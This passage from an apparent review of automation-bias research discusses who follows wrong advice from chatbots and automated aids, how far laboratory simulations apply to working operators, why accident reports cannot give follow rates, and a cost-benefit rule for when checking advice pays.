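Shaw and Nave's participants took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and answered questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). In the pooled data, when people received a wrong answer, they submitted it 73.2 percent of the time and overrode it with the right one 19.7 percent of the time. Excluding the few cases in which they overrode it but were still wrong, they followed it about 79 percent of the time.

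| Person | Approximate share who follow, by the reported odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Average on all three measures | 79% |
| One standard deviation above average in trust in AI | 94% |
| One standard deviation above average in need for cognition | 63% |
| One standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence | 58% |

These conversions are rough and probably overstate the strength of the predictors, because odds ratios from this kind of model describe a single person and exaggerate the difference between groups. Even so, the associations look stronger than those for working memory and personality described earlier.

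Trust was the most consistent predictor of following the chatbot, predicting it in both of the first two experiments. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. They also took the intelligence test at the end, but following a chatbot is unlikely to change a person's score.

In the first experiment, people with higher fluid intelligence tended to follow fewer wrong answers. In the second, fluid intelligence was not associated with how often people followed the answers, but that analysis combined right and wrong answers. More intelligent people would probably accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and these effects could cancel out.

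People with higher fluid intelligence also solve more of these puzzles unaided, and someone who already knows that the ball costs five cents can easily reject an answer of ten. Their advantage in rejecting wrong advice may therefore come from knowing the answer. That would reconcile Shaw and Nave's result with Berger's finding that better performers did not use advice differently once they had disagreed with it. An experiment could test this by asking people for an answer before the chatbot opens and comparing only those who got it right.

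Need for cognition seems to affect mostly whether people consult the chatbot. In the first experiment, people who scored high opened it less often, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. People with a stronger wish for quick, definite answers followed the chatbot more, which resembles the result for closed-minded students in Skitka's aircraft scenario. The evidence for both results is weak (p = 0.036 for the chatbot), and Shaw and Nave measured this trait in only one experiment.

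Trust ratings would be a poor way to choose operators, even if they predict who follows advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies and concludes that trust measures do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Trust can predict how much advice someone takes, as the difference between Anna and Ben illustrates, without predicting how well they choose which advice to take.

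### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested whether people who understand AI are more alert to its errors. If they are, an employer could teach that understanding. The study gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national-security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

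Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding. If novices and experts both follow wrong advice less than the people in between, a straight-line analysis would show little effect, which could explain why familiarity with AI often fails to predict anything. A short introductory course could then make some people more likely to follow wrong advice, by moving them from suspicion to confidence. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge, and those who know a lot about AI also tend to differ from others in education and occupation.

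In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy had better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less susceptible to automation bias. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and AI. But the academy selects its students, so the difference could have existed before any training. ChatGPT's errors also worsened the diagnoses of the physicians in Pakistan, even though they had received AI training.

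## How far laboratory simulations apply to working operators

Most AutoCAMS participants had used the aid for only a few hours when it gave its wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues name this as the main limit of their experiments. They consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who would run such a system, and a microworld more complex than the usual laboratory task. But people at work form habits with an aid over months and years, and Manzey and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much compressing this into a couple of hours changed the strength of the effects. They suspect that they underestimated how hard it is to return to manual work after relying on an aid, but they don't say whether the shares of participants who followed the wrong diagnosis are too high or too low.

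### Eight differences between a microworld and a job

Laboratory simulations differ from real work in more than working hours. The table shows whether each difference is likely to raise or lower the share of people who follow wrong advice.

| Feature of the microworld | Compared with work, the laboratory share is probably | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Student participants | Too high or too low | Students have less experience, but have just trained on the system |
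| Hours of use instead of years | Too low if the aid at work almost never fails | Long success gives people more reason to stop checking |
| Explicit warnings to check | Too low | A working operator may have heard the warning years ago |
| Readings that always expose the error | Too low | Evidence at work can be missing or ambiguous |
| Checks that take seconds | Too low | A check at work may require a phone call or a walk to a valve |
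| One staged failure | Too high or too low | The researchers choose how hard the error is to see |
| No real harm | Too high, except perhaps in emergencies | People have less reason to be careful |
| No colleagues | Slightly too high | Somebody else might catch the error |

Years of use could give an operator much better grounds for skipping a check than a student has in a simulation. An aid that is wrong 14 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of getting 20 diagnoses in a row right, so a student who has seen 20 correct ones has only weak evidence that the aid is dependable. By the same standard of evidence, an operator who has seen 1,000 correct diagnoses in a row can rule out any error rate above 0.3 percent.

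Years of use can also make operators less likely to follow wrong advice. If an aid fails once a month, an operator who has worked with it for five years has probably seen dozens of failures. In AutoCAMS, a single early failure made students much less likely to follow the next wrong diagnosis. If somebody tells operators when the aid was wrong, the share of laboratory participants who follow it at its first failure would then be too high an estimate for operators with that much experience.

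A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting a computer-read electrocardiogram. The AutoCAMS results may therefore apply outside busy control rooms, even though participants also had two side tasks.

Mistakes in a simulator cause no real harm, and it is hard to judge how this affects operators' behavior. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message were in a simulator. In a real aircraft, they might have checked more carefully, or the fear of leaving a fire burning might have made them act even faster.

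Colleagues may help little, since Skitka's crews of two did no better than students working alone, though researchers know less about how crews monitor together than about how a single pilot does it. Training, doctrine and certification can also change how far operators defer to a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army ran its Patriot missile system with how the US Navy ran AEGIS, a ship's combat system, and describes the Army's practice as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. The share of participants who follow wrong advice in a laboratory reflects only the rules that the researchers set.

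Laboratory simulations may misestimate the share of working operators who follow wrong advice. More of the differences between simulations and real work make the laboratory figure too low than too high, but nobody has measured the size of each effect, so the total error could go in either direction. The effect of having a second person independently check every recommendation could outweigh all the others.

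### Professionals in realistic simulators

Studies of professionals in realistic simulators remove some of these differences. In the 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots, half of them captains, each flew for an hour in a full-mission simulator, using their airlines' own checklists and procedures. The flight included several events that tested how they monitored the automation. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements and afterwards tested their understanding of the system.

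The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the indicators of the automation's mode, which determines what the autopilot does, such as climb or hold an altitude. They often failed to check a mode they had selected or to notice when the mode changed by itself. Sometimes they looked at the indicator but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

This resembles the AutoCAMS students who opened every necessary reading without taking it in, but here it happened to professional pilots using a system they flew for a living. The study doesn't show what share of pilots follow wrong advice, because the automation gave none. It mostly changed modes as designed, and the pilots lost track of the changes. Gaps in their knowledge also contributed, so not every missed change was a lapse of attention. The second pilot was also acting as an experimenter, so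 even this flight lacked an ordinary crew.

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can be aware of something without looking straight at it. A click log has only the first problem, because a student who never opened a hidden AutoCAMS reading can't have seen it in peripheral vision. The log is therefore better evidence than eye tracking that someone lacked information, but the flight simulator is closer to the job.

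An earlier experiment with pilots did include wrong advice. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) tested two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft in flight. One reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with accurate information from either aid than they did without one. They did worse with wrong information than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

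Sarter and Schroeder included a condition without an aid, so their result shows that wrong advice itself can mislead professionals. Their pilots also had to interpret contradicting evidence such as a vibration or a change in handling, which is more like the evidence people get at work than the numbers AutoCAMS students can read. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended actions, but the small groups in the first of the 2012 AutoCAMS experiments didn't show this pattern.

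Professionals follow wrong automated advice at widely different rates, so no single rate can be used to correct student results. Nearly all the pilots followed the false fire message, while the rested military sonar operators accepted only about a quarter of wrong cues. The tasks differed so much that neither figure shows how professional experience affects the rate.

### Why accident reports cannot supply the share

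Accidents happen under real working conditions, but they are poor evidence of how often operators follow wrong advice. Investigators see the operators who followed it and had an accident. Operators who caught the error, or who followed the advice without having an accident, usually leave nothing to investigate.

Suppose the aids at two plants each give 1,000 wrong recommendations. Operators follow 50 of them (5 percent) at the first plant and 500 (50 percent) at the second, and one in ten of those followed leads to an accident. Investigators would study five accidents at the first plant and 50 at the second, and at both plants they would find that every operator involved had followed the aid. From the accident counts alone, they couldn't tell whether the second plant's operators were more prone to follow wrong advice or its aid had been wrong ten times as often.

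Real accident figures also don't show what share of operators rely too much on automation. The US road-safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes in connection with Tesla's Autopilot. According to Kahn and colleagues, its initial investigations found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. Dividing 13 by 1,000 doesn't give the share of drivers who rely too much on Autopilot, because the crash data leave out drivers who took the wheel in time. Dividing by the two million vehicles that Tesla later recalled doesn't work either, because that is the number of cars, not the number of times the system made an error.

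Kahn and colleagues also treat the British Post Office scandal as automation bias. Prosecutors relying on a faulty accounting system wrongly charged 736 sub-postmasters, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the officials who saw the false shortfalls believed them.

Accident reports can still show that a kind of error occurs outside the laboratory. In 2003, US Patriot crews in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. So people at work don't always stop following a system when they notice signs that it is unreliable, but two incidents are too few to show how often they stop.

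Investigators' findings of complacency also need careful interpretation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports that British rail investigators listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75 percent of track-worker accidents and incidents going back to 2005. This is a share of accidents and incidents, so it doesn't show what share of workers were complacent. In a near miss at Bessacarr in 2015, a team had already walked back from their work site once that day while trains were running, without any trouble, and assumed they could do it again after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. Investigators apply the label only after something has gone wrong, so the figures leave out teams who took the same walk and met no train.

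Routine records can solve this problem, because they include the days when nothing went wrong. Aerossurance mentions flight data showing low compliance among business-aviation pilots with checks of the flight controls before take-off. These checks don't involve automated advice, but an employer could similarly record each recommendation from an automated aid and the operator's response. Someone would then have to establish which recommendations were wrong, including those that operators rejected.

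### When is it reasonable not to check?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling operators complacent for missing something. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that the label means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

Moray and Inagaki pointed out that an operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so each look takes attention away from the others. Each display therefore has a best rate of checking, which balances the attention a look takes against the consequences of missing something. An operator who checks at exactly this rate will still miss some failures. If the best rate is once a minute and a fault shows for only 15 seconds, that operator misses three out of four such faults. Moray and Inagaki concluded that researchers should infer complacency only when someone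 checks less often than the best rate, whether or not that person missed a failure.

The same reasoning applies to checking advice. Suppose that an aid makes 1,000 recommendations a year, one of which is wrong. A check takes 15 seconds and always exposes an error, and following the wrong recommendation creates an hour of extra work. Checking everything takes a little over four hours a year and saves one. Never checking therefore takes the least time, but an operator who never checks will follow the wrong recommendation when it comes. If every operator at the plant reasoned this way, they would all follow wrong advice while using their working time efficiently.

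More generally, a check is worth its cost when

p · d · L > c

where p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, d is the probability that a check would expose the error, L is the loss from following it and c is the cost of the check. In the example, c is 15 seconds and L is 3,600 seconds, so with perfect checks it pays to check only if the aid is wrong more than once in 240 recommendations. If a check exposes only half of the errors, the aid has to be wrong more than once in 120.

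| Loss from following the wrong recommendation | Expected loss per unchecked recommendation, if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | Cost of a check | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 seconds | 15 seconds | Accept without checking |
| 10 hours | 36 seconds | 15 seconds | Check |
| 100 hours | 360 seconds | 15 seconds | Check |

The rarity of failures alone doesn't excuse missing one. An aid that is wrong once in 1,000 times still needs checking if the wrong recommendation could destroy an engine or kill a patient. The person who does the checking may also not be the one who bears the loss. For example, skipping checks saves time for a clinician with a full waiting room but can harm the patient.

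In AutoCAMS, students took about 20 seconds to send a repair order, and a wrong order wasted at least 60 seconds. By the rule, if checking took up 15 of the 20 seconds, it would save time only when the aid was wrong more than one time in four. Even if a failed repair wasted two minutes in all, the break-even point would be one in eight. In the first of the 2012 experiments, the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, so judged by time alone, the students should have tried the recommended repair first. Most of them checked anyway, perhaps because the researchers had told them to or because they took the danger to the imagined spacecraft seriously. An operator without that instruction could have a good reason to behave like the followers.

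### A standard for checking a single diagnosis

Manzey's group replied to Moray and Inagaki that it is easier to judge whether someone has checked a single diagnosis than whether they have monitored a whole plant well. The best rate for watching a plant is hard to define because it depends on how fast each reading changes and how serious each kind of miss would be. For a single diagnosis, the designers of AutoCAMS know which readings are needed to test it, so a student who opened only one of three necessary readings had not verified it, whatever the consequences of a miss.

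This defines a complete check but doesn't show that the check was worth making. In the laboratory, researchers relied on an instruction to get participants to check. A written procedure can do the same at work if people have time to follow it.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept a similar limit. They argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, even if contradicting evidence exists. Their example is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza to list potential targets. They cite evidence suggesting that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target before approving it. They attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful or malicious use of the system, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets or act on what they found. On this view, a high rate of acceptance at work may be due more to the pace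 imposed on operators than to the operators themselves.

Scoring operators against a fixed set of readings can also give low scores to those who have good reason to check selectively. An experienced operator may know that the aid is nearly always right about leaks but often wrong about sensors, and so check only its advice about sensors. That operator's average checking score would be mediocre, even though the skipped checks were the least useful.

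*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tested people against a model of costs, using data from an earlier flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. People whose automation had constant, high reliability had a higher-cost pattern of monitoring under this model. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they performed poorly because they had grown complacent.

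In that model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. This can be consistent with the rule above, where p matters, because reliability changes the best policy only when the error rate crosses the break-even point. With a break-even point of one in 240, an operator should check both an aid that is wrong half the time and one that is wrong a tenth of the time. Laboratory aids usually fail far more often than the break-even rate, because an experimenter can't wait through 1,000 correct recommendations for one error.

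### What should carry over to work

The laboratory findings on how people come to follow wrong advice should apply best to working operators. Professional pilots, like the AutoCAMS students, looked at displays without grasping what they meant. Both the students and pilots dealing with ice did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. These results come from different people and different equipment, so they are unlikely to depend on the details of one microworld. Experiencing a failure probably also changes operators' behavior in the same direction as in the laboratory, but the AutoCAMS experiment followed this effect for only about two hours, and an operator might have forgotten the lesson after a year.

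The laboratory percentages should not be applied to working operators. In the AutoCAMS experiments, the share of participants who followed wrong advice ranged from about 5 to about 75 percent, even though the participants were similar students doing nearly the same task. Control rooms also differ from the laboratory, because errors can cause real harm and operators work with colleagues and may have used the aid for years. An employer who wants a figure would have to test how its own staff respond to a wrong recommendation in its own simulator, using its own aid and procedures. Even that figure could be too low, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

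Researchers also do not know whether the people who follow wrong advice in a laboratory are the same ones who would follow it at work. The AutoCAMS experiments collected no data on the students after the laboratory sessions. To find out, researchers would need to give working operators several wrong recommendations in a simulator, then compare the results with routine records of how the same people handled wrong advice on the job.
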